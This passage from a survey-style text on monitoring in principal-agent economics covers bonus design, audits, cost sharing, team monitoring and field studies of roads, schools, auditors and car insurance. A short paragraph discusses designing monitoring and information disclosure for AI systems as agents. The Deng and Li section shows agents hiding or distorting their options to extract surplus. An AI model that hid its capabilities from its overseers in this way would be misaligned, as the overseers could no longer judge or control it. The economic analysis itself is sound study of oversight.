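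*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a health insurer pays a patient to exercise but sees only weekly weight measurements. Its formulas divide the cost of effort by the same difference in chances, but measure payments by their value to the patient. In the example, the good signal must be worth 15 to the agent and the bad one −10. If the agent minds each unit lost twice as much as it values a unit gained, the designer can charge only 5 after a bad signal, and the average payment rises from 10 to 11. With the sharper signal, the average payment falls to 10.1.

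### When is an extra signal worth using?

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the *informativeness principle*: when a designer already pays by results, an extra signal has value if and only if it provides information about effort that the results do not. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition.

The designer can add a small side payment to the existing contract that is positive when the signal is favourable, negative when it is not, and zero on average. A very small gamble barely lowers a risk-averse agent's expected utility, while the incentive it adds to work grows in proportion to its size. The designer can then make the rest of the contract less risky.

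In Holmstrom's example, a repairman looks after one part of a machine, and that part lasts longer on average if he works harder. Another part, outside his control, can also fail. Suppose a year of running is worth 1,000, and at the effort the designer wants, the repairman's part lasts half a year on average and the other part lasts a year. If the designer sees only that the machine stopped after four months, Holmstrom's formulas give a payment of 250. If the designer can tell which part failed, the payment is 141 if it was the repairman's part and 563 if it was the other. Knowing which part failed lowers the average payment for the same effort from 391 to 344, and the repairman is no worse off.

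Holmstrom noted several limits of his informativeness principle. It applies only if the signal costs nothing to obtain or write into the contract, and it does not measure how much the signal is worth. Even an informative signal may be useless if the designer can use only simple contracts, such as a fixed share of the results.

Under limited liability, an informative second reading doesn't always lower the average payment. Suppose the designer in the first example can take a second reading only after a bad first one. An agent who shirks is more likely than one who works to produce a bad reading followed by a good one, so paying for that sequence would reward shirking. The agent already gets nothing after a bad reading, so the designer can't cut pay further, and the average payment stays at 20. If the designer instead takes the second reading only after a good first one, the average payment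 falls to 13.3. The designer should therefore double-check good readings, whereas lenders in the costly-verification models audit poor reports.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, find exactly when debt is the best contract for a manager financed by investors, as it was for Townsend's lender. The manager's pay can't be negative, exceed the firm's output, or rise by more than one unit for each extra unit of output. Under debt, the manager keeps whatever is left after the fixed repayment.

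An extra signal, such as a credit rating, can change only the size of the repayment, and it does so only if it gives information about effort beyond the fact that output exceeded the repayment. Proof that a failing firm's manager was lazy has no use in the contract because the manager already gets nothing.

According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, several researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the contracts ignore. But under limited liability, an efficient contract may also ignore informative signals, so finding such signals doesn't prove that the pay is inefficient.

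### Choosing what to measure

In Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), *Optimal Monitoring Design*, the designer pays for its signals, whereas the signals discussed so far were free. For example, a manager might listen to as many of an employee's calls as they like, at a constant cost per hour.

The designer keeps a running score, equal to the employee's total performance so far minus the total that the desired effort would produce on average. The designer stops monitoring when the score reaches an upper or lower limit. The employee receives a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the score reached the upper limit.

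Suppose the limits are +3 and −1, in units where luck adds a variance of 1 per hour. An employee who makes the desired effort reaches the upper limit one time in four, and the manager listens for three hours on average. A little extra effort raises the chance of the bonus at a rate of ¼ × 3 = 0.75. The bonus must be worth the cost of that extra effort divided by 0.75, by the same formula as before.

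The contract has only two wages because the manager chooses when to stop listening. A stopping rule can produce any spread of final scores that averages zero, and the listening time needed equals the variance of that spread. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that the cheapest spread has just two possible scores. If the manager always listened for a fixed time, every score would be possible and each favourable one would call for a different wage. The two-wage result may explain why single bonuses are common, although earlier theory usually predicted more complicated schedules.

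The result holds only if the employee dislikes risk strongly enough. Otherwise, the designer can do better with limits such as +10 and −0.01. The manager then listens for six minutes on average and pays a very large bonus about one time in 1,000. By making the bonus rarer and larger, the designer can bring its cost as close as it likes to what it would be if it could see effort. This resembles Becker's advice on rare, heavy fines, but with a bonus instead of a fine.

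An agent who can choose the signal would choose a different one than the designer would. Suppose effort is worth 30 to the designer and costs the agent 10. The agent will pick a signal that is good with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.6 if it shirks. To induce effort, the bonus must then be 10/0.3 = 33.3, which makes the average payment 30 and gives the agent the whole surplus of 20. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (2023) proves that, in general, the designer ends up with only what it could get without any costly effort.

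### Sharing costs when effort is hidden

A designer can often audit what a job cost without knowing how hard the firm tried to save money. First-price payments under monitoring repay that cost in full, so the firm has no reason to keep it down.

Suppose two types of firm are equally likely. Without effort, one would spend 60 on the job and the other 65. Cutting spending by *e* costs a firm's managers *e*²/20 in effort, so the ideal cut is 10, at an effort cost of 5. The table compares what the designer pays.

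| Payment rule | Firm that would spend 60 | Firm that would spend 65 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the audited cost | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Fixed price of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Best single sharing rule (firm bears 75% of its cost) | 59.06 | 60.31 | 59.69 |
| Choice of a fixed 57.5, or 31.25 plus half the audited cost | 57.5 | 61.25 | 59.38 |
| Designer sees effort and type | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |

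If firms are repaid their costs, neither makes a profit, but neither tries to cut costs. Under a fixed price, both make the ideal effort, but the price must cover the costs of the higher-cost firm, so the other makes a profit of 5. ISEG, a Lisbon business school, presents these as the two extremes in its lecture slides on regulation.

With the menu, the first firm takes the fixed price and cuts its spending by 10. It makes a profit of 2.5, the same as it would by sharing costs. The second firm would lose money at the fixed price of 57.5, so it shares costs and cuts its spending by only 5. The designer accepts this weaker effort because giving the second firm more reason to save would also make its contract more attractive to the first firm, which would then need a higher fixed price to keep choosing it.

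*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) solves the general problem of a regulator who observes a firm's cost but neither its effort nor its type. The regulator does best by sharing cost overruns linearly. With many types of firm, the regulator offers a menu of such contracts, and firms that expect low costs choose those closer to a fixed price.

If there were only two types, the designer could do even better by paying 61.25 only when the audited cost is exactly 60. This would halve the first firm's profit, but the second firm would get nothing if bad luck raised its cost to 61, whereas a linear contract would charge it half a unit for the overrun.

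Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended the analysis to repeated contracts. A firm that reveals low costs in the first period may face tougher terms from the regulator in the next.

### Agents who hide what they can do

The designer must know the agent's options to use the bonus formula. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies an agent who shows the designer only some of them. Over repeated dealings, the designer learns the agent's apparent options and works out the cheapest contract for those options, without suspecting that the list is incomplete or distorted.

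If the designer cannot audit costs, the agent takes the whole surplus. When a job is worth 30 to the designer and costs the agent 10, the agent claims that it costs 30, and the designer pays 30.

If the designer can audit costs, the agent must bear whatever cost it claims, as it must when the designer monitors over-reports, but it can still profit. Suppose a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works, at a cost of 10, and never succeeds otherwise. Success is worth 50. A fully informed designer would pay a bonus of 12.5 for success, or 10 on average, and keep the whole surplus of 30.

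The agent instead shows two ways of working. It can work half the time, at an average cost of 5 and with a 0.4 chance of success, or work all the time but waste effort worth 7, so that a 0.8 chance of success appears to cost 17. The second way appears to cost 12 more and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the designer must now pay a bonus of 12/0.4 = 30 for success to get it. The agent receives 24 on average and keeps 7 after subtracting the full cost of 17. The designer keeps 16, more than the 15 it would get if the agent worked half the time.

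Deng and Li prove that an agent facing such audits can always secure at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the highest possible surplus. The designer is guaranteed a minimum share only if the agent's options do not differ too widely in value; otherwise, the designer's share can be arbitrarily small. The designer never gains from the agent's selective disclosure.

A designer who suspects that its list of the agent's options is incomplete can protect itself by paying the agent a fixed share of the results. Dütting and colleagues report a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll that such a contract gives the best worst-case guarantee when the designer knows only some of those options.

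### Monitoring within a team

For specialised work, a colleague on a similar task may be the best judge of an agent's effort. In Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, a team leader assigns each agent a question with two possible answers. An agent who works learns the right answer, at a cost of 10 in this example, and one who shirks submits an uninformed guess. The leader knows the answer to one question for free, and similar questions tend to have the same answer.

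The leader pays an agent a bonus if its answer matches its monitor's. Suppose the leader's and agent 1's questions have the same answer 90% of the time, as do agent 1's and agent 2's, while the leader's and agent 2's have the same answer 82% of the time. A guess matches half the time, so agent 1's bonus is 10/(0.9 − 0.5) = 25 and its average payment is 22.5.

| Who monitors whom | Average pay, agent 1 | Average pay, agent 2 | Total |
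|---|---|---|---|
| Leader monitors both | 22.5 | 25.6 | 48.1 |
| Leader monitors 2; leader and 2 monitor 1 | 20.3 | 25.6 | 45.9 |
| Leader monitors 1; 1 monitors 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45.0 |
| Leader and 2 monitor 1; 1 monitors 2 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 42.8 |

The last arrangement is the cheapest, but under it both agents working and both agents guessing are equilibria. If agent 1 guesses, agent 2 has nothing useful to match and does better by guessing too. If agent 2 guesses, agent 1's bonus no longer covers its cost of effort.

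Ichihashi and colleagues look for contracts, with bonuses slightly above these minimums, under which every agent works regardless of what they expect the others to do. The cheapest such contract always arranges monitoring in a chain. The leader monitors agent 1, whose task is closest to the leader's own expertise, agent 1 monitors agent 2, whose task is the next closest, and so on. Agent 1 has reason to work whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 can expect agent 1 to work. Agent 2's answer also gives useful evidence about agent 1's effort, which the chain does not use.

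Monitoring costs also affect which questions the team studies. Closely related questions are easier to monitor but teach the leader less. In one example with four agents, monitoring costs shrink the best spacing between tasks from 0.22 to 0.16 of the range of questions that matter, so the team neglects the questions furthest from the leader's expertise.

Keeping assignments secret removes most of this loss. The leader usually assigns the agents different questions, but occasionally gives two of them nearly the same question and promises a very large bonus for matching answers. No agent knows when this has happened, so all of them work.

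Some designers can observe only the joint performance of a group. *Monitoring Teams* studies which agents to evaluate together and what bonus to pay each one when the group performs well. In its hiring example, the designer cannot evaluate the first and last stages of recruitment together without including the interviews in between.

### Having information and revealing it

A designer must also decide whether to tell the agent what monitoring has found. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, which treats AI systems as agents working over time, separates *monitoring capacity* (how much the designer can find out) from the *information-use policy* (what the designer discloses and how it affects later decisions). The paper concludes that more capacity gives the designer more options, but full disclosure may not be best because it changes how the agent behaves next.

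Suppose a job has two stages. Working in a stage costs the agent 10 and produces a good signal with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 if the agent doesn't work. If the designer keeps the first signal secret until the end, it can pay 41.7 when both signals are good and nothing otherwise. The agent then works in both stages, and the average payment is 26.7. But if the agent learns before the second stage that the first signal was bad, it has no chance of the bonus and stops working. To keep the agent working whatever the first signal is, the designer must in effect pay a separate bonus of 25 for each stage, or 40 on average. Revealing the first signal therefore raises the average payment by half, even though the designer monitors the agent just as much.

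In this framework, the designer can reward the agent with access to tools, computing power and external systems instead of money, granting or withholding that access according to what earlier monitoring found. A designer who cannot see an AI system's actions needs such incentives even if it knows everything about the system's abilities and aims.

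## Which monitoring assumptions hold in practice?

Most of the models so far assume a monitor that observes the right quantity, imposes the stated consequences and reports honestly. They also assume that agents care only about money and effort, so monitoring affects them only through their pay. Field and laboratory studies test parts of these assumptions in car insurance, village schools, road building and pollution control.

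### Can a designer impose an exaggerated cost?

Receipts, one way to make an agent bear the cost it claims, fail if the seller is willing to write a false one.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A village team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for the whole grant. Olken describes how suppliers can inflate the prices or quantities on their receipts and pass part of the excess back to officials. To estimate what each road cost, his engineers took ten core samples from it, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The researchers also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

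In villages without extra audits, reported prices almost exactly matched market prices, and inflated quantities accounted for the whole gap between reported and actual spending. A monitor can easily look up the price of gravel but has to dig up a road to find out how much gravel is in it. A designer who relies on receipts should therefore expect agents to lie about whatever is hardest to check.

A false receipt lets an agent keep most of an overstatement. Suppose a contractor's gravel costs 6, and the supplier charges 1 to write a receipt for 9. Under first-price payment, the contractor receives 9, spends 7 and gains 2. First-price payments resist collusion only among agents whose costs the designer monitors, and the designer does not monitor the supplier's costs.

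A designer who knows how large this leak is can allow for it. Let *ε* be the share of an exaggeration that the agent recovers, which is 2/3 for the contractor. The scaled VCG payment described earlier pays a winner who reports *b* the amount *b* + *λ*(*v* − *b*), where *v* is the lowest rival report. A winner with a true cost of *t* who exaggerates by *d* then gains

*λ*(*v* − *t*) − (*λ* − *ε*)*d*,

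so exaggerating does not pay if *λ* is at least *ε*. The designer therefore has to pay at least a share *ε* of the extra amount that VCG would cost without monitoring. The five-edge path costs 5 with perfect enforcement, 7.50 if owners recover a tenth of any exaggeration, 21.67 if they recover two thirds and 30 with no monitoring at all.

Computers look better suited to this kind of monitoring, but clients can manipulate some of the quantities being monitored. *Ginseng* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Posener and colleagues) studies cloud providers, which divide one computer's memory among clients and cannot see inside their programs. If a provider gives more memory to programs that keep fetching data from disk, clients can trigger needless fetches. If it gives more to programs that use their memory heavily, clients can access memory they don't need. This extra activity may hurt clients somewhat, but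 nothing makes the harm match the need they are faking.

Even an accurate reading would not show what the memory is worth. In one example, two online shops each display 10,000 pages for every sale. One typically sells goods for $100 and the other for $10, so a displayed page is worth ten times as much to the first shop.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues therefore auction the spare memory instead of trying to measure need, using a relative of VCG that lets clients bid for amounts they can use. In tests with two benchmark programs, the total value to clients was 83% to 100% of the highest possible, and 6.2 to 15.8 times what existing methods achieved. The provider still controls how much memory each client gets, but it relies on payments to learn what that memory is worth.

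### What does monitoring do to driving?

A car insurer learns little from past claims about how likely a driver is to have an accident, because the average driver files a liability claim, for damage done to others, only about once in ten years. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than 1 million drivers in 22 American states between 2012 and 2016, when a large insurer introduced voluntary monitoring. New customers could plug in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months. They received a small discount for agreeing, and later a discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on their monitoring score.

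The score still predicted claims after monitoring ended. In the next six months, drivers whose score was one standard deviation worse than average filed 29% more claims. The best-scoring fifth of drivers had about 60% fewer claims than people who had declined monitoring, and the worst-scoring fifth had about 40% more. At renewal, the average monitored driver paid 7% less than an unmonitored one.

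Monitoring also changed how people drove. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Drivers filed about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car. This reduction accounts for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers during monitoring. The rest arises because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

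A driver who is careful for six months and then relaxes has in effect reported a safer type than the true one. The device cannot detect this misreport, but the driver has to drive safely to make it, and the scores still rank drivers well afterwards. The 30% estimate may overstate the effect of monitoring everyone, because people who expect they can improve have more reason to volunteer. The insurer also did not assign monitoring at random. Jin and Vasserman could check only that the two groups' claims moved in parallel after monitoring ended, which they did.

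Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the auto insurer's monitoring programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would pay $93 to avoid being monitored, which covers lost privacy, extra effort and the trouble of deciding. On the average six-month premium of $632, the discount for agreeing is about $29 and the average renewal discount is about $44, so a typical driver needs two renewals before the discounts exceed $93.

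If monitoring were no burden to drivers, the safest would accept it, the insurer would raise prices for the rest, and the next safest would then have reason to accept. Cheap policies from rival insurers and drivers' dislike of monitoring stop this process. The models in earlier sections assume the designer can impose monitoring. When agents can refuse it, the participation constraint has to cover the burden of being watched as well as the effort of the work.

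### Does monitoring work when pay depends on it?

Seva Mandir, a charity in rural Rajasthan, India, runs schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher is absent. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, report that teachers were absent 44% of the time before the charity tied pay to photographed attendance in 57 randomly chosen schools. Each teacher in these schools received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of the day. A day counted as attended if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each extra day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. The charity reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but it dismissed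 nobody during the study.

Over 30 months of surprise visits, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations after a year. When the schools were open, visitors found teachers in the camera schools teaching as often as those in the comparison schools, so they did not seem to be turning up and neglecting the class. The charity kept the scheme going, and four years after it began, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the comparison schools.

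The cameras monitored teachers imperfectly. Duflo and colleagues had both photographs and a surprise visit for 1,337 days, and the two agreed on 80% of them. On 13% of the days, the school was open but the photographs did not count, often because they were taken too close together in time. On 4%, the teacher was missing in the middle of the day but had valid photographs from the start and end of the day.

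The scheme introduced the cameras and the new pay at the same time, but the pay rule lets us separate their effects. Suppose a teacher has attended five days and only five working days remain in the month. Even perfect attendance would bring the total to ten, so the teacher will earn 500 rupees regardless of attendance, although the camera still records every absence. When the next month starts, extra days can raise pay again. Teachers in this position became more likely to attend at that point, while those who had already passed ten days did not.

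Duflo and colleagues also used the camera schools' records to estimate a model of teachers' daily decisions. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which suggests that pay explains the whole improvement. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no school had cameras without the new pay rule. According to the model, the charity could get the same attendance for 22% less by paying 75 rupees a day only for days beyond the 21st. This resembles the earlier result that the cheapest bonus rewards only a near-perfect record.

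### Why do certain audits leave money missing?

Olken's road experiment studied audits that were certain to happen but couldn't easily prove anything. He randomly selected areas containing 283 of the 608 villages, and the villages there learned before construction that government auditors would inspect their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

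Missing spending on the roads fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, or from 29.1% to 19.9% when Olken included smaller works such as culverts. The first drop is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data reduces it to 4.8 points, but most of his estimates are close to 8 points. The threat itself seems to have caused the change, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

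About a fifth of the money was still missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures. In 38% of villages, the team had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% it lacked receipts for some spending. Such findings are suspicious but do not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. However, villages with better record-keeping scores had less money missing, so the audits provided a noisy signal of theft.

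In Olken's Indonesian village audits, the chance of a check was 100%, but the chance of proof was much lower and the penalty was usually embarrassment. The auditors mostly lacked the heavy penalties that Becker's advice requires. Penalties still mattered, because the audits had the greatest effect where the village head would face an election within two years. Olken estimates that about 6% of spending was missing in those audited villages.

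The audits also led village officials to give more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Olken suggests that nepotism may have replaced some of the theft, although officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

The road experiment compared only two audit rates, so it cannot show how behaviour changes as checks gradually become rarer. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor varied the rate at which a company checked its call-centre employees' work. Many employees cheated more when checks became rarer, as Becker's analysis implies. Many others did not respond, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. A designer who assumes every agent will exploit every gap in monitoring may therefore pay for more monitoring than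 the mechanism needs, but can't tell in advance which agents will exploit the gaps.

Strong pay incentives can create misconduct for a monitor to catch. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* examines more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 call-centre workers. Paying workers based on their relative performance raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. In the bonus models of the previous section, an agent can improve its signal only by working harder, whereas these workers could also falsify their own results or damage someone else's.

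### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor may have reasons to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the cost of taking the readings at most plants. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

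Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, the regulator changed four things:

- It assigned the auditor at random.
- It paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

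Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

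The repeated readings apply probabilistic detection to the auditor. If one reading in five gets a second check and the check always reveals a lie, the penalty for a false reading must be at least five times the auditor's gain from lying to deter it. Central payment lowers that gain, because a plant can no longer reward a favourable report with next year's contract. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, although they give non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay had an effect of its own. The reform also relied on the technical agency being honest.

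People who benefit from a project do not always monitor it well. In a separate part of Olken's experiment, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall missing spending did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a direct interest in being paid, but had no effect on missing materials, where each villager could leave the checking to others. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village officials from directing the forms to their supporters.

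Collecting the information also has to be worthwhile for the monitor. The car insurer pays drivers for their data with discounts and can profit because its competitors cannot see the scores. When Jin and Vasserman simulate a rule that makes the data public, the insurer offers less for the data, fewer people accept monitoring and consumers are worse off. This result comes from their model of the market, since no state in their data had tried such a rule.

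### Does control reduce goodwill?

Being watched may make people less cooperative even when it does not change their pay. Falk and Kosfeld tested a related idea in a 2006 laboratory experiment, and Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated part of it. One participant, the agent, has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to another, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. The principal can first require the agent to give at least 10. A selfish agent gives 10 if forced and nothing otherwise, so control helps the principal when the agent is selfish.

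Falk and Kosfeld found that some agents gave less when forced to give a minimum amount, and that principals lost more from this than they gained from control. For example, suppose half the agents are selfish and the other half would freely give 30. If control makes the selfish agents give 10 more, it hurts the principal when it lowers the generous agents' gift below 20.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer also observed such hidden costs, but they called their replication unsuccessful. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) then reported four repetitions with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not enough to significantly undermine its benefits.

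However, when the same participants filled in a questionnaire that asked them to imagine workplace situations and state how motivated they would feel, their answers resembled those in the original study. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran another version with 228 participants who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People therefore seem to resent control more when acting on that resentment costs them nothing, and surveys may overstate how much monitoring harms effort.

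The game does not strictly involve monitoring, because the forced minimum restricts the agent's choices without observing them. The field studies come closer to monitoring, and they show little sign of a backlash that outweighs the benefits. The teachers with cameras attended more for years and taught just as often when present, although their scheme also let them earn more. The drivers who accepted monitoring drove more safely, but most new customers avoided it. Where people can leave or refuse, monitoring may do much of its harm by lowering participation, which a laboratory game with a fixed pair of players cannot measure.

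### How much does each model demand of the monitor?

The table ranks the main models from least to most demanding. The order is a judgement based on how much the monitor has to know and enforce, and whether the designer can make up for the monitor's mistakes.

| Model | What the monitor must do | Closest evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a noisy signal | Observe something that effort makes more likely | Cameras halved teachers' absence, together with new pay |
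| Probabilistic detection | Catch some lies, with a penalty large enough to deter them | Audits in Indonesia cut missing money by about a third; repeated readings in Gujarat were part of a successful reform |
| Verification of under-reports | Notice every job that takes longer than promised | None |
| Costly verification | Learn the truth from each check, and check as announced | Auditors in Indonesia came as announced but rarely found proof |
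| Monitoring of over-reports | Make agents bear the whole of an exaggerated cost | False receipts and padded memory use show how agents can avoid it |
| Compensation-and-bonus | Observe the actual hours and make every delay costly | None |
| Max-monitoring | Hold agents to the highest cost they have not ruled out, and recognise honest ones | None |

The first two models work even with poor monitors, because a larger bonus or penalty can make up for a weaker signal. The others, in their basic forms, need perfect monitoring. With verification of under-reports, an honest owner whose machine breaks down appears to have lied and loses its pay. Exaggeration becomes profitable under monitoring of over-reports with first-price payments if there is even a small chance that it goes undetected.

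Monitoring of over-reports has the strongest theoretical results, but none of these experiments tests it. The villages had to account for a fixed grant, and nobody made them spend what they claimed. A laboratory could test it by asking participants how many minutes they need for a task, paying them for that time and keeping them at their desks until it has passed. Because participants would do equally well by exaggerating or being honest, the experiment should also include a small scaled VCG bonus, to see whether people need a strict incentive to be honest.

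Researchers also have not tested whether people find it obvious that they gain nothing by exaggerating. An experiment could compare clock auctions and sealed bids with a sealed report that the designer enforces, and vary how sure participants are of enforcement.

For the less demanding models, the main gap is in separating the effect of being observed from the effect of being paid for what the monitor sees. An experiment that gave some teachers daily monitoring without the pay incentive would help do this, but Duflo, Hanna and Ryan wanted to run one and found it was not feasible. Designers also need to know how often real checks miss lies and how often they flag honest people. Of these studies, only the comparison of photographs with surprise visits measures disagreement in both directions, and some of the schools that were open without valid photographs may have closed early, in which case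 the photographs were right to flag them.
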